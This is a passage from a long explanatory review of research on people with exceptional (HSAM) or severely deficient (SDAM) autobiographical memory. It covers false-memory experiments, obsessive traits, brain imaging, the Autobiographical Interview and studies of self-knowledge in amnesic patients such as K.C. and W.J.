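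The advantage also depends on whose life a story is about. In a 2017 experiment covered by the 2024 review, an experimenter asked participants everyday questions, such as how their weekend had been, and told them stories in return, including one about seeing a gun on campus. A week and a month later, the people with HSAM remembered their own answers unusually well, but they recalled the experimenter's stories no better than anyone else. Hearing the stories was also part of their own day, so if they automatically recorded everything that happened to them, they should have remembered the stories unusually well too.

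People who recall nearly every day of their lives get mostly ordinary results on standard memory tests. In the 2012 study, LePort and colleagues found no reliable advantage when participants repeated strings of digits, redrew an abstract design from memory or learned pairs of words. Several participants found the digits so hard that they turned them into dates. But the group was about twice as good as the comparison group at putting names to unfamiliar faces, and recalled more of a short story that the experimenter read to them. Their ability may therefore extend slightly beyond their own lives, but much less than their recall of dates would suggest.

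The number of days people can recall may be separate from how intensely they relive them. In one of the brain-imaging studies in the review, eight people with HSAM and 21 others recalled the first or last time they had done various things. The people with HSAM found their memories faster and described them in more detail, but the two groups gave similar ratings for how strongly they relived the events and how emotional the memories were. Eight people is a small sample, and no one can compare their own reliving directly with another person's. Still, the result suggests that Jill Price's report of feeling every old emotion at full strength may not be typical of HSAM.

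### False memories

In *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) gave 20 people with HSAM and 38 controls matched for age and sex a series of tasks that often produce false memories. They told participants that the study was about personality and slideshows, because people who know they are being tested for false memories tend to be more cautious.

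In the first task, participants saw twenty lists of fifteen related words. A list might include "bed", "rest" and "nap" but not "sleep", the word that connects them. A few minutes later, participants said which words they had seen. People with ordinary memories often falsely remember seeing the missing word, and the people with HSAM did so just as often.

The second task used two sets of photographs, one of a man stealing a woman's wallet while pretending to help her and one of a man breaking into a car. Participants later read accounts of the two scenes that contained six false details among 94 true sentences. The researchers then tested what the participants remembered from the photographs.

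In the third task, the researchers told participants that there was film of United Airlines Flight 93 crashing in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001 and asked whether they had seen it. No such film exists. They asked once in a computer questionnaire and again in an interview, where they explained more carefully which film they meant.

| Result | People with HSAM | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Missing but related words "recognised" | 70.3% | 70.8% |
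| Unrelated new words "recognised" | 19.7% | 25.2% |
| Words from the lists correctly recognised | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| False details accepted, out of six | 2.65 | 1.92 |
| Claimed in the questionnaire to have seen the film | 20% | 29% |
| Claimed in the interview to have seen the film | 10% | 18% |

The people with HSAM recognised more of the words that had been on the lists, but they also accepted more of the false details about the photographs. The groups did not differ reliably on the other measures. Both groups again showed distortions in two further tasks, one about imagined events and one about past emotions. The people with HSAM were more consistent about some past emotions but not others.

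Patihis and colleagues traced the extra errors about the photographs to two personality traits. People with HSAM scored higher on absorption, the tendency to become deeply involved in an experience, and on a measure of vivid fantasy. When the researchers controlled for these traits, the difference between the groups was no longer reliable. Someone who pictures a written scene vividly may later mistake it for one of the photographs.

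None of these tasks planted a false memory of a participant's own private life. The plane crash task came closest, because most participants had lived through the news of that day. Talbot and colleagues point out that people with HSAM might resist false suggestions better when the subject is a birthday or a family holiday. The findings are compatible with the excellent scores on the document checks. Patihis and colleagues suggest that people with HSAM may be accurate about their everyday lives partly because they seldom encounter false information about them. But relatives may give different versions of an event such as a family quarrel, and someone with HSAM could adopt a wrong detail while feeling completely certain of it.

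### Obsessive traits and rehearsal

Marcus's explanation for Price's memory, that she keeps going over her life, may apply to HSAM in general. Many people with HSAM have obsessive habits that could lead them to do the same. In the 2012 group, nine of the eleven said they hoarded things, needed their belongings in strict order or avoided germs. Some kept large collections of toys, newspapers or television guides that they could not throw away.

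The best-known figures come from the 2016 study, in which 32 people with HSAM averaged 31.75 on an inventory of obsessional symptoms. In a 1970 study, 17 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder averaged 33.3 and ordinary adults averaged about 10. But the people with ordinary memories whom LePort and colleagues tested averaged 23.2. One possible reason is that the 1970 researchers questioned people in person, while LePort and colleagues used an online survey. If the online version raises everyone's score, it also makes people with HSAM look more like patients than they are. People with HSAM scored about 8.5 points higher than the 2016 comparison group, which is a real difference but much smaller than the gap of more than 20 points between them and the ordinary adults of 1970.

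The link between obsessional traits and memory is uncertain. Among 19 people with HSAM, those with more obsessional symptoms gave more consistent details when LePort and colleagues asked about the same week twice. Differences in symptoms accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in consistency. In the imaging study of eight people, however, obsessional traits had no clear relation to how fast participants retrieved memories or how many details they gave.

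A correlation would not establish the cause in any case. Obsessive habits might lead people to rehearse their past, but remembering so much of the past could also make them feel a need for order, and some third trait could produce both. The inventory also isn't a measure of rehearsal, since it includes items on checking and contamination, which need not involve thinking about the past.

A person can have HSAM without obsessive-compulsive disorder. Mazzoni and colleagues found no sign of the disorder in BB, and other researchers found none in GC, the man who passed the tests at 75 and 80. These cases don't rule out rehearsal, because people may enjoy going over their memories without feeling compelled to. LePort and colleagues doubt that anyone could deliberately rehearse every day of a life, which would take as much dedication as a memory champion gives to memorizing decks of cards. They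 suggest that people with HSAM rehearse incidentally, for instance by comparing today with the same date in earlier years while stuck in traffic.

### Memories that come unbidden

In 2026, Cleary and colleagues described a woman with HSAM who reported frequent involuntary memories. Her score on a questionnaire about them was two standard deviations above the average from earlier research. Cleary and colleagues propose that each involuntary memory strengthens her memory of the event, so these memories could serve as rehearsal without any effort. KCL, another person with HSAM whose case was published in 2026, also often has memories he did not try to recall.

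The idea fits what many people with HSAM say about themselves. But if scores on this questionnaire follow a bell curve, about one person in forty will score at least as high as the woman did, and HSAM is far less common than that. Frequent involuntary memories therefore can't be enough to produce HSAM, even if they contribute to it. Her score also depends on her own estimate of how often memories come to her. Frequent involuntary memories may also be an effect of HSAM, because someone with better memories may have more involuntary ones.

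Many people with HSAM get through their work without being overwhelmed, even though any date, smell or song might bring back an old day. To explain this, Talbot and colleagues (2025) proposed that such people might be unusually good at inhibition, the ability to hold back unwanted thoughts and responses. They tested the idea with DT, a 33-year-old Italian journalist who had scored 93 percent on the Random Dates Quiz. DT reports that he can control what he recalls. His scores for obsessive-compulsive symptoms and autistic traits were below the clinical cut-offs.

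DT and twenty men of similar age and education completed six tasks. In one, they had to suppress the obvious ending to a sentence such as "Hens produce…" and finish it with a word that made no sense, such as "bananas". In another, they saw colour words in the wrong colour of ink and had to name the ink colour. DT was no faster than the other men. He scored above their average on all eleven measures of accuracy, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

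These results count against the idea that DT relies on exceptional inhibition, although he could still have a slight advantage. Some tasks were so easy that almost everyone scored near the maximum, which left him little room to do better. Only one of the six tasks dealt directly with memory, and it used word lists. A person might be average at suppressing words and still be good at keeping painful personal memories out of mind.

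Talbot and colleagues suggest that having so many memories may prevent a flood of involuntary ones, because a smell or song linked to many events may be less likely to bring back any one of them. That would explain DT's calm, but it fits poorly with the woman in Cleary and colleagues' study, who has both HSAM and very frequent involuntary memories. People with HSAM may differ in this respect, in which case no single account of how memories come to mind would apply to all of them.

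### Forgetting on purpose

Another possibility is that people with HSAM are bad at forgetting. Santangelo, Pedale and colleagues (2025), in *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory*, tested this with 12 people with HSAM and 30 others. Participants lay in a brain scanner and saw 54 words, one at a time. A few seconds after each word, a letter signalled whether to remember or forget it. About five minutes later, they saw all the words again, mixed with 54 new ones, and had to say which were old.

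Both groups recognised fewer of the words they had tried to forget, with a drop of 10 percentage points for the people with HSAM and 12 for the comparison group. These results were about four times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. At least for single words, then, people with HSAM can forget on instruction about as well as other people.

The experiment leaves open whether people with HSAM forget old days more slowly for some other reason, since forgetting a word on instruction is different from gradually forgetting an ordinary day. The test also came after only five minutes, which may be too early to reveal what is unusual about HSAM, because the 2016 study found no difference in the amount people recalled during the first week. The 12 participants averaged 65 percent on the Random Dates Quiz, which is the pass mark in the American studies, so unless they all had the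 same score, some fell below it.

The scans did show that people with HSAM had more activity than controls in areas towards the front and back of the brain that help with attention and memory while they read each word, before they knew whether to remember it. They also had more activity along the middle of the brain when they successfully forgot a word. Santangelo and colleagues think that people with HSAM process everything more thoroughly at first and then have to work harder to discard it. They acknowledge other explanations for the extra activity during reading, including that the words reminded participants of events in their lives. If so, this activity would result from having a great many memories and would not explain why people with HSAM have them.

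### Conflicting brain findings

Brain scans have not yet revealed a common cause of HSAM. The 2012 study found differences in nine brain areas between eleven people with HSAM and a comparison group. A study of HK, who is blind, found that his hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, was smaller than usual. Other teams found nothing structurally unusual in the brains of RS or GC. Studies of how the hippocampus works with other areas at rest are also inconsistent, with some connections seeming stronger in people with HSAM and others weaker. Talbot and colleagues note that some of these findings may reflect individual peculiarities unrelated to memory. Even a difference shared by everyone with HSAM could result from decades of unusual remembering.

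The scans leave it unclear what kind of memory HSAM involves. BB usually reported finding a memory within two seconds of seeing a date. Mazzoni and colleagues suggested that he could do this without relying on the hippocampus, and that his memories had become more like facts, which people generally retrieve faster than events. Santangelo's group did find activity in the hippocampus when people with HSAM searched for memories, but it had prompted them with descriptions of events instead of dates. If Mazzoni and colleagues are right, the date quizzes partly measure an extraordinary store of personal facts, from which the person may then relive the day. A high score alone would then not show that someone has more episodic memory in the full sense.

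Explaining HSAM by retrieval speed has the same problem. People with HSAM retrieve their memories faster than others do, but anyone who knows something well can retrieve it quickly. Fast access may be part of HSAM itself, so researchers would still have to explain where it comes from.

### The missing measures of the self

The 2024 review reports no measure of self-concept or the sense of self-continuity in any of its twenty papers, and the 2025 studies of inhibition and forgetting did not include one either. The research therefore provides almost no evidence on whether people with HSAM know themselves better or feel more strongly that they are the same person as before, though it provides a good deal on how much they remember. Price's statement that her memory is her sense of self is personal testimony that no group results support or contradict.

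Personality questionnaires are the closest these studies come to measuring the self. People with HSAM scored higher than others on absorption, fantasy and one measure of anxiety, and were less comfortable with ambiguity. Their empathy scores were ordinary. The questionnaires measured traits, but not whether people with HSAM describe their own traits more accurately or in more detail than others do. To test this, researchers could compare participants' descriptions of themselves with those given by close friends. They could also ask people with and without HSAM how connected they feel to themselves at 15 or 25, and include people with and without obsessive traits in both groups.

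People generally remember information better when it concerns themselves, and Palombo and colleagues, who named SDAM, have suggested that this effect is especially strong in people with HSAM. This would explain why participants remembered their own answers but not the experimenter's stories. RS, who can recite passages from the *Harry Potter* books, seems to do so with the help of memories of when she read them. If the theory is right, an unusually strong habit of relating things to oneself could preserve the memories. Researchers who found a firmer sense of self in people with HSAM would then have to establish whether it was a result of remembering so much or the cause.

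## Laboratory studies of people who cannot relive their past

A claim of SDAM is harder to check than a claim of HSAM. Researchers can test HSAM by asking about dates and looking up the answers, but SDAM concerns an experience the person says they have never had. There is also much less published research on SDAM. When Conti and colleagues described DR in 2023, they knew of only three earlier cases, all from the 2015 study by Palombo and colleagues in Toronto. Much of the later work comes from the same group.

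### The first three cases

Susie McKinnon was the first of the three. In 2008, Palombo and Levine reported early results for her, under the initials S.M., in *Impaired Autobiographical Memory in a Healthy Person*. One of their tests was the Remember/Know task, in which people study a series of items and later say, for each one they recognise, whether they remember the moment of seeing it or simply know that it was there. S.M.'s episodic memory was impaired, but her memory for facts was relatively intact and her intelligence was in the superior range.

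By 2015 the team had added two men. Jarrett (2015), in *Some perfectly healthy people can't remember their own lives*, describes the three participants as AA, a 52-year-old married woman (the same person as S.M.); BB, a 40-year-old single man; and CC, a 49-year-old man who lived with his partner. (This BB is not the British student with HSAM.) Two were from the United States and one was from Britain, according to the University of Toronto. All three had jobs and had become fully aware of the problem in their late teens or early adulthood. Two had been depressed many years earlier, but the researchers found no sign that the depression had lasted.

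The three mostly scored at or above the normal level on tests of intelligence, memory and mental performance. They did badly when they had to draw a complicated abstract figure from memory, and Palombo and colleagues thought this weakness in visual memory might help explain why they could not relive events. AA also had trouble copying the figure, so her poor drawing from memory may reflect difficulty taking in the figure as well as retaining it.

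### Counting the details of an event

To test memory for real events, the researchers used the Autobiographical Interview, which Levine and others introduced in 2002. The person picks one event from each of five periods of life and describes it without interruption. The interviewer then encourages them to say more, and finally asks specific questions, such as about the weather, the room or what they were thinking. Scorers divide the transcript into small pieces of information and label those that belong to the chosen event "internal" and the rest "external".

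Suppose the woman who married in 2004 describes her brother dropping the ring. Scorers would classify her account roughly like this:

| What she says | What it is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| My brother dropped the ring | Part of the event | Internal |
| It rolled under a chair | Part of the event | Internal |
| I was terrified we had lost it | A feeling at the time | Internal |
| He has always been clumsy | A fact about a relative | External |
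| I hate people staring at me | Knowledge of herself | External |
| A wedding needs two witnesses | General knowledge | External |
| My cousin's ring got stuck the year before | A different event | External |

Three of the seven details are internal, a ratio of 0.43. Researchers often use this ratio because talkative people produce more details of every kind.

Scorers can apply the rules consistently. In *Classification of general and personal semantic details in the Autobiographical Interview*, by Renoult, Armson and colleagues, seven trained scorers sorted the external details of the same ten memories into finer categories, and their agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the rules depend on what a person says, not on how they know it. If the bride had learned about the chair from a photograph, the detail would still count as internal. The external details are also a poor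 measure of how well someone remembers facts, because the interview doesn't ask for facts. Older adults in the same study gave about twice as many facts about their lives as young adults did, but this doesn't mean the young adults didn't know such facts about their own lives.

AA, BB and CC gave significantly fewer internal details about their youth and teenage years than fifteen people of similar age and education. Their accounts of recent events were closer to normal. Palombo and colleagues suggested that this was because the scorers had counted doubtful details as internal and because the participants had learned to make up for their poor memory by studying diaries and photographs. The participants said they had almost no sense of reliving either recent or old events. They also had trouble imagining future events.

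### Brain activity during recall

Brain scans of the three showed less activity than in the comparison group in several areas that people normally use to recall their lives, including the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the precuneus, towards the back of the brain. The team also recorded the three participants' brain waves during a face recognition test and found that a signal that usually accompanies recollection was missing. People can often recognise a face without recollection, from familiarity alone.

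These measures support what the three said about themselves, but they don't show the cause, because anyone who does not relive an event would presumably show less activity in the areas that reliving uses. The scans showed no damage. The right hippocampus was slightly smaller than in the comparison group, whereas people with developmental amnesia, which results from early brain damage, have lost a great deal of tissue in memory areas. The researchers urged caution because they had tested few people and had made "a large number of statistical comparisons", as quoted by Gizmodo.

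Fuentemilla, Palombo and Levine (2018), in *Gamma phase-synchrony in autobiographical memory*, tested S.M. again with events known to have happened. She and eight other people carried audio recorders for months and described everyday events within hours. They also recorded themselves reading from a book about local neighbourhoods. Later they listened to thirty-second clips while a scanner measured the magnetic fields from their brain activity. After each clip they rated how vividly it brought the event back, from 1 to 10.

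| Average rating | S.M. | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Personal events, overall vividness | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Personal events, visual imagery | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Readings from the book, overall vividness | 1.4 | 1.7 |

When the comparison group listened to their own events, fast brain rhythms became more synchronised across distant parts of the head than when they listened to the book. S.M. showed no such increase. But she was also older than the others (53, compared with 24 to 42), and her recordings were made longer before she heard them (about 10 months on average, compared with about 5). Fuentemilla and colleagues think the delay made little difference, since recordings up to three years old still produce vivid memories in healthy adults. S.M.'s age is harder to rule out as an explanation because she was the only person compared with the group.

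S.M.'s ratings were very low but reliably higher for her own life than for the guidebook. She may have had a faint sense of reliving some events, or she may have used the scale to indicate that a clip was about her. A defender of the episodic necessity claim could argue that a rating of 2.6 out of 10 still reflects some reliving.

### DR

DR first came to the laboratory in Rome in 2017. She said that her memory frustrated her, particularly when a friend was astonished that she had forgotten a trip they took together. She performed normally on tests of attention, on learning word lists and stories, and on drawing a complex figure from memory. She therefore lacked the visual weakness that the first three people shared, which means it can't be a necessary part of SDAM.

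DR's internal ratio in the Autobiographical Interview was lower than that of seven women of similar age and education. The difference was clearest for childhood, present for adolescence, and not significant for any later period. The 2015 study found much the same pattern. However, the result is fragile because the overall difference only just reached significance (p = 0.04), and the reported figures imply a one-sided test. DR also gave far more factual details than the other women. Adding facts lowers the ratio even when the number of event details stays the same, so her low ratio doesn't prove that she recalled less about the events.

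She also had trouble with some facts. Her score for public events fell below the normal cut-off for two of the three periods tested, and she knew little about famous people. Nobody had reported this in SDAM before. If other people with SDAM have the same difficulty, the usual description of them as learning facts normally will need to be qualified.

Conti and colleagues found that DR's cortex was thinner than that of five other women in four areas, some of which contribute to autobiographical recall. The p-values ranged from about 0.025 to 0.043, which is weak evidence if the researchers compared many areas. In a second scan, DR saw labels for events in her own life and for people she had known, and had to say whether each came before or after the previous one. She ordered the people as accurately as the comparison group and the events slightly but not significantly less accurately. While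 she ordered events, part of her visual cortex was more active than in the other women. Conti and colleagues suggest that she was working harder to make up for her poor memory. This differs from the reduced activity in AA, BB and CC, but they were trying to recall events in detail, while DR only had to order them.

### The tour of the hospital

People choose which events to describe in the Autobiographical Interview, and someone with SDAM may choose events they have heard about many times. *Exit light, enter night* (Simpson, Baena Pérez and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by testing everyone on the same event. Nine people with SDAM and nine others took an audio-guided tour of artworks and installations at Baycrest Hospital in Toronto. They answered true-or-false questions about the items' appearance and order immediately afterwards and again after 12 hours, a week and a month.

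The people with SDAM did at least as well as the others on the first two tests. After a week their scores had dropped steeply, especially for the order of the items. Sleep recordings from the first night showed no significant differences between the groups. Simpson and colleagues conclude that people with SDAM take in events normally but forget them unusually fast.

This pattern is roughly the reverse of the one found in HSAM. People with HSAM recalled the past week about as well as anyone else and did better only at longer delays, while people with SDAM remembered as much as the comparison group for at least 12 hours and less after that. The SDAM result needs repeating because each group had only nine people, and so far it has appeared only as a conference report. It is still the best evidence on the condition in one respect, because the researchers knew exactly what everyone had seen.

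### Missing events or missing experience

The tour is relevant to a disagreement about what people with SDAM lack. They may have memories of events and lack only the experience of reliving them. S.M. can describe recent events about as richly as other people, and DR could name events from each period of her life and put them in order. If someone remembers what happened, where and in what order, it seems odd to say they have no memory of the event.

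The other possibility is that the event memories are missing and facts take their place. Someone could leave the hospital knowing that the sculpture came before the video, much as they might know the order of stops on a bus route. True-or-false questions can't distinguish this knowledge from reliving the walk. The results for older events are easier to interpret, because AA, BB and CC gave fewer details, and prompting did not help McKinnon.

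Both descriptions may be right at different times. S.M. reported little reliving even of events she could describe well, which suggests that having the details is not enough to relive an event. Weeks or years later, many of the details have gone too. People who relive an event may also rehearse it, so those who never relive anything may lose the details sooner. Nobody has tested this in SDAM, and the steep drop within a week would leave little time for rehearsal to make such a difference.

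### The overlap with aphantasia

Reliving an event usually involves picturing it, so people with aphantasia might be unable to relive events simply because they can't form mental images. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* compared 14 people who had lacked imagery all their lives with 16 people without aphantasia. The people with aphantasia gave fewer internal details about events and felt less confident about their memories. While they tried to recall events, their hippocampus was less active than the comparison group's and their visual areas were more active. One of DR's visual areas was also more active.

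People with SDAM often say that they have little or no imagery. But in 2023, Conti and colleagues knew of no study that had formally tested imagery in SDAM, so the evidence for an overlap with aphantasia came mainly from self-reports and from similar, though not identical, interview scores. Milton and colleagues (2021) found that people with aphantasia gave fewer event details about both recent and remote periods, whereas in SDAM the shortage was clear only for remote periods.

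A person may be unable to relive an event because of a problem with memory, with imagery or with the feeling of having been there. For example, a woman who was present when a ring fell might have forgotten that it fell. She might know that it fell but be unable to picture it. Or she might picture it clearly but feel as if she were watching a film about a stranger.

McKinnon's reaction to her wedding photographs is some evidence for the third. Even with the pictures in front of her, she feels that she is looking at someone else's wedding. But the photographs show her from outside, and reliving the day would normally mean seeing it from where she stood. Better evidence would come from a person with SDAM who could picture an apple, a beach or a friend's face as well as anyone else. If such people exist, a general lack of imagery can't explain their condition.

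*Missing images* (2025), a review of memory in aphantasia and blindness, argues that vivid memories of events depend on the ability to construct scenes in the mind. People blind from birth seem to build such scenes from sound and touch. HK has HSAM and is blind, so exceptional recall of one's life doesn't require sight. These cases make it less likely that mental pictures are essential, but they leave open whether a person needs some kind of imagined scene. People with SDAM might also differ from one another, with some lacking only mental pictures and others unable to assemble a scene from any of the senses.

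### Brons's bundle of abilities

Brons (2019), in *Aphantasia, SDAM, and Episodic Memory*, thinks these cases show a problem with the concept of episodic memory. Philosophers and psychologists have defined an episodic memory as one that is about something that happened to the person, can carry emotion, and involves re-experiencing the event through imagery. If re-experiencing is essential, people with aphantasia or SDAM have no episodic memory, yet Brons holds that they have personal and emotional memories. He concludes that the features are independent abilities, or modules, that normally work together.

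On this view, episodic memory is not a "natural kind", a category that exists in nature and not just in how we sort things. Ordinary memory, aphantasia and SDAM are different combinations of modules, and once we know which modules a person has, saying that they have or lack episodic memory adds little.

The argument explains why the dispute about missing events is so hard to settle. S.M. has some of what people usually mean by "episodic memory" and very little of the rest, and the term doesn't specify which part should count. The argument also makes the episodic necessity claim harder to state, because a defender would have to say whether the self needs knowledge of particular events, the emotion attached to them or the experience of reliving them.

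It is less certain that the modules are fully independent. McKinnon knows about the attack on her husband but doesn't feel the old fear when she thinks of it, so she may lack the emotional part as well as the reliving. For Brons's claim to hold in her case, she would need other memories that still move her. Even separable parts can form a useful category. Vision is a useful category, although brain damage can destroy a person's perception of colour and leave their perception of movement intact.

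### Low end or separate condition

Levine's group generally regards SDAM as the low end of normal variation. In a study that Baycrest (2015) publicised, Signy Sheldon and others asked 66 healthy young adults how well they remembered events and facts from their lives. Their answers fell between those typical of HSAM and SDAM. Fuentemilla and colleagues report that the ratings of event memory also varied with the strength of the connections between memory areas deep in the brain and areas at the back. If ordinary differences in memory go with ordinary differences in the brain, SDAM could be the low extreme of that variation.

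For *Cortical thickness and volume differences in individuals with Severely-Deficient Autobiographical Memory*, Peng and Levine (2025) scanned a larger group of people with SDAM, although their conference abstract does not give its size. Overall, cortical thickness and volume were comparable to those of healthy people. Some areas associated with factual memory were, if anything, slightly thicker. The right hippocampus is usually larger than the left, but in people with SDAM the two were closer in size or the left was larger. Peng and Levine interpret this as a sign of greater reliance on words and facts. Their results do not support the idea that DR's thinner cortex is a general feature of SDAM, and they fit normal variation better than injury.

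Other comparisons suggest that SDAM is a separate condition. Conti and colleagues liken it to developmental topographical disorientation, in which otherwise healthy people have never been able to find their way around, and Jarrett compares it to lifelong difficulty in recognising faces. In each case one ability is far below the person's others, which would not be expected in someone who is slightly below average at every kind of memory.

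Conti and colleagues take DR's poor knowledge of public events as support for a single scale with HSAM at the other end, because people with HSAM are very good at public events. But researchers use a quiz about public events to decide who has HSAM, so anyone who passes it will be good at them, whether or not that knowledge is closely connected with memory for one's own life. A single scale also fits poorly with the imaging study in which people with HSAM rated their reliving no higher than others did.

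A smooth range of scores would not show whether SDAM is a distinct condition or the low end of ordinary variation. Adult height varies continuously, and most very short people are at the low end of that variation, but some have a rare genetic condition that stopped them growing. Measuring their height can't show which people have the condition. Similarly, a few people with SDAM could have a particular developmental cause while others are at the low end of the ordinary range. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test a large sample of people who had not volunteered because of memory problems, and then look for a separate cluster at the bottom or a cause that only some low scorers share. Sheldon's study can't settle this because none of its 66 young adults was at the extreme.

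### How far to trust the diagnosis

Every diagnosis of SDAM starts with a person who says that they cannot relive their past. Because they have never had the experience they say they lack, they have to infer what other people mean by it. Someone who hears friends talk about "going back" to a childhood kitchen might imagine something close to a hallucination and conclude that they can't do the same, when their own memories are fairly typical. Others may rate a dim impression as vivid because they have never had a clearer one.

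The evidence for SDAM is often a low score, which a person could also get by being tired, unhappy or reluctant to talk, whereas nobody can fake a high score on the HSAM quizzes. Conti and colleagues did not test DR for exaggeration, but they argue that she had no lawsuit or disability claim that would have rewarded it, and that her normal scores on many other tests fit a specific problem. The hospital tour is another reason to believe participants with SDAM, because they did at least as well as everyone else on the first test, and people who were exaggerating or not trying would probably have done badly.

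The brain measures help because they do not depend on a person's choice of words, but they are currently too uncertain to diagnose an individual. No published cut-off separates a brain with SDAM from one without it, and the signals come from comparisons of very few people. When the self-report, the interview scores and the brain measures agree, as they largely did for AA, BB and CC, it is reasonable to believe that the person relives far less than most people do. Establishing that they relive nothing at all requires stronger evidence. Even S.M., the most thoroughly studied case, rated her own past slightly above the bottom of the scale.

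## Self-knowledge in people without episodic memory

No published study of SDAM appears to have measured the self directly. Researchers have tested the memory, intelligence and brain activity of people with SDAM, but they do not seem to have compared these people's descriptions of their own character with descriptions by friends, used a standard measure of how connected they feel to their younger selves, or scored their life stories for coherence. The best evidence is still what people such as Susie McKinnon and Sadie Dingfelder say about themselves.

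The evidence therefore has to come from research on amnesia. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have asked people who lost their episodic memory through injury or illness to rate their own traits, tell their life stories and say whether they are still the same person. These patients are an imperfect substitute for people with SDAM, because most lost their memory as adults, many struggle to learn anything new, and an injury that destroys memory can harm other abilities too. SDAM is lifelong, has no known injury as its cause and leaves the ability to learn facts largely intact, so people with it should find it easier than most amnesic patients to learn what they are like. They can probably do whatever the patients can, but when the patients fail at something, the cause may be a difficulty that people with SDAM don't have.

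### K.C. and his new personality

K.C. was riding his motorcycle home from work when he went off the road. He was unconscious for about three days, and surgeons removed a blood clot from the left side of his head. In July 1982 he went home to his parents' care. He could not recall any event from his life, before or after the accident. His personality had also changed. At an examination in 1986 he was alert and cooperative but strikingly apathetic, and showed little emotion.

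Endel Tulving twice gave K.C. a list of trait words and asked how well each one described him. He also asked K.C.'s mother to rate her son on the same words. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) reports that K.C.'s two sets of answers agreed on 78 percent of the traits, and that his answers agreed with his mother's on 73 percent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since K.C. and his mother would have agreed on about half the words if each had accepted half of them at random.

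Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) point out in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* that K.C.'s ratings matched his mother's view of his personality after the accident, not before it. This makes the result more impressive, because he could not have been relying on what he knew about himself before he was injured. Tulving, who published the case in 1993, concluded that K.C. had updated his knowledge of himself in the same way as his other knowledge about the world.

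K.C. could have learned what he was like without recalling any event. People may form a running summary of their behaviour as it happens, so a man who feels indifferent day after day comes to know that he is indifferent, even though he forgets each of the days. K.C.'s parents could also have told him. If his mother often said he had become quiet, his agreement with her would partly reflect what she had told him.

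Other patients have been less aware of changes in their own personalities. *Who Are You?*, a paper in Psychological Science, followed seven people with a rare and severe inability to form new memories after damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus. Their repeated ratings of their own personalities were stable over a year but differed from their caregivers' ratings. The gap shrank when the caregivers described what the patients had been like before their injuries, so the patients seemed to be describing their former selves. Similarly, the self-ratings of K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, matched her daughter's description of her before the illness but not her current behaviour. She could still describe her daughter's character, but not that of a caregiver she had known for only two and a half years.

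A stable self-description is therefore weaker evidence than an accurate one, because it can be stable when the person has stopped learning about herself. People with SDAM do learn new facts, so in this respect they are more like K.C. than the other seven, and few of them will have changed as abruptly as he did. They still change between the ages of 20 and 60, and researchers could usefully test whether their view of themselves lags behind what their friends have noticed.

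### W.J. during and after amnesia

K.C. never recovered his episodic memory, so no one could test whether he would have described himself differently if he had. Klein and colleagues could examine this question in W.J., an 18-year-old student who fell and hit her head in the first week of her second term at college. Five days later she could not remember anything that had happened to her in the previous six or seven months. She knew which classes she had taken and who her friends were, but she could not recall attending a class or doing anything with a friend. When the researchers gave her 24 words such as "car" or "lonely" and asked for a related event from the past six months, she could not recall any. Three other students of about her age recalled an event for 96 percent of the words.

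On the same day, W.J. rated herself on 80 traits, first as she had been since arriving at college and then as she had been in high school. Her boyfriend rated her too. Four weeks later, when her memory for events before the fall had returned, she rated her college self again. Two women at the same stage of college also rated themselves twice, and their boyfriends rated them once.

| Ratings compared | W.J. | The two other women |
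|---|---|---|
| Herself at college, rated four weeks apart | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Herself at college and her boyfriend's view of her | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Herself in high school and, after recovery, herself at college | 0.53 | Not tested |

These are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. W.J. was about as consistent as women whose memory was intact on both occasions, and her boyfriend agreed with her description of herself as well as the other women's boyfriends agreed with theirs. She accepted 19 unflattering traits, such as boring and undependable, and rejected 8 flattering ones, so she was not just flattering herself.

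The third row addresses the objection that W.J. might have assumed she had not changed since high school. She could still recall some of her life before college, although that memory was patchy too. If she had made this assumption, her high-school ratings should have predicted her later college ratings as well as her earlier college ratings did. The high-school ratings predicted them less well, and Klein and colleagues infer that during her amnesia she knew something about how college had changed her. The difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. She might also have guessed how people change when they leave home and made the same guess twice, although her boyfriend's ratings suggest that her picture of herself was roughly right.

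Klein and colleagues acknowledge that W.J. may have drawn on older memories she had not lost, and that the trait words may have prompted memories that the other words did not. Her case is also limited as evidence about SDAM because her amnesia lasted weeks, and she had formed her view of herself at college while her memory was working normally. It is good evidence that people don't need to look through their memories each time they describe themselves, but it can't show that a person could have built up the description without ever having had such memories.

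The method would suit SDAM well. McKinnon and her husband could both fill in the same questionnaire about her in an afternoon, and comparing their answers would give better evidence of her self-knowledge than another press interview in which she says she knows who she is.

### Imagining how one would act

Psychologists who use trait ratings have usually assumed that people answer from memory. A woman asked whether she is independent might already know that she is, or she might remember repairing her own washing machine. Juskenaite and colleagues propose a third way of answering, called introspective computation, in which she imagines the machine breaking down, notices that she feels inclined to fetch a screwdriver, and concludes that she is independent. This would require no stored information about herself.

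They developed the idea partly to explain D.B., who lost all his episodic memory after a cardiac arrest. He had also lost some of his knowledge of facts, but his ratings of himself agreed with his daughter's ratings of him. His ratings of her did not reliably match her own. Klein proposes that the brain stores knowledge of one's own traits separately from other facts, in a store that is unusually resistant to damage. Juskenaite and colleagues think D.B. could instead have worked out his traits as he answered. That would help him rate himself but not his daughter, because he could not feel her inclinations.

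The seven patients who described their old personalities are a problem for this theory. If they had imagined what they would do, their answers should have fitted the people they had become, unless the injury had also made them bad at imagining their own behaviour. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to question people soon after their personality has changed, before they have had time to learn about it. They knew of no study that had done this. K.C. was tested more than ten years after his accident, so he had had plenty of time to learn about his new personality.

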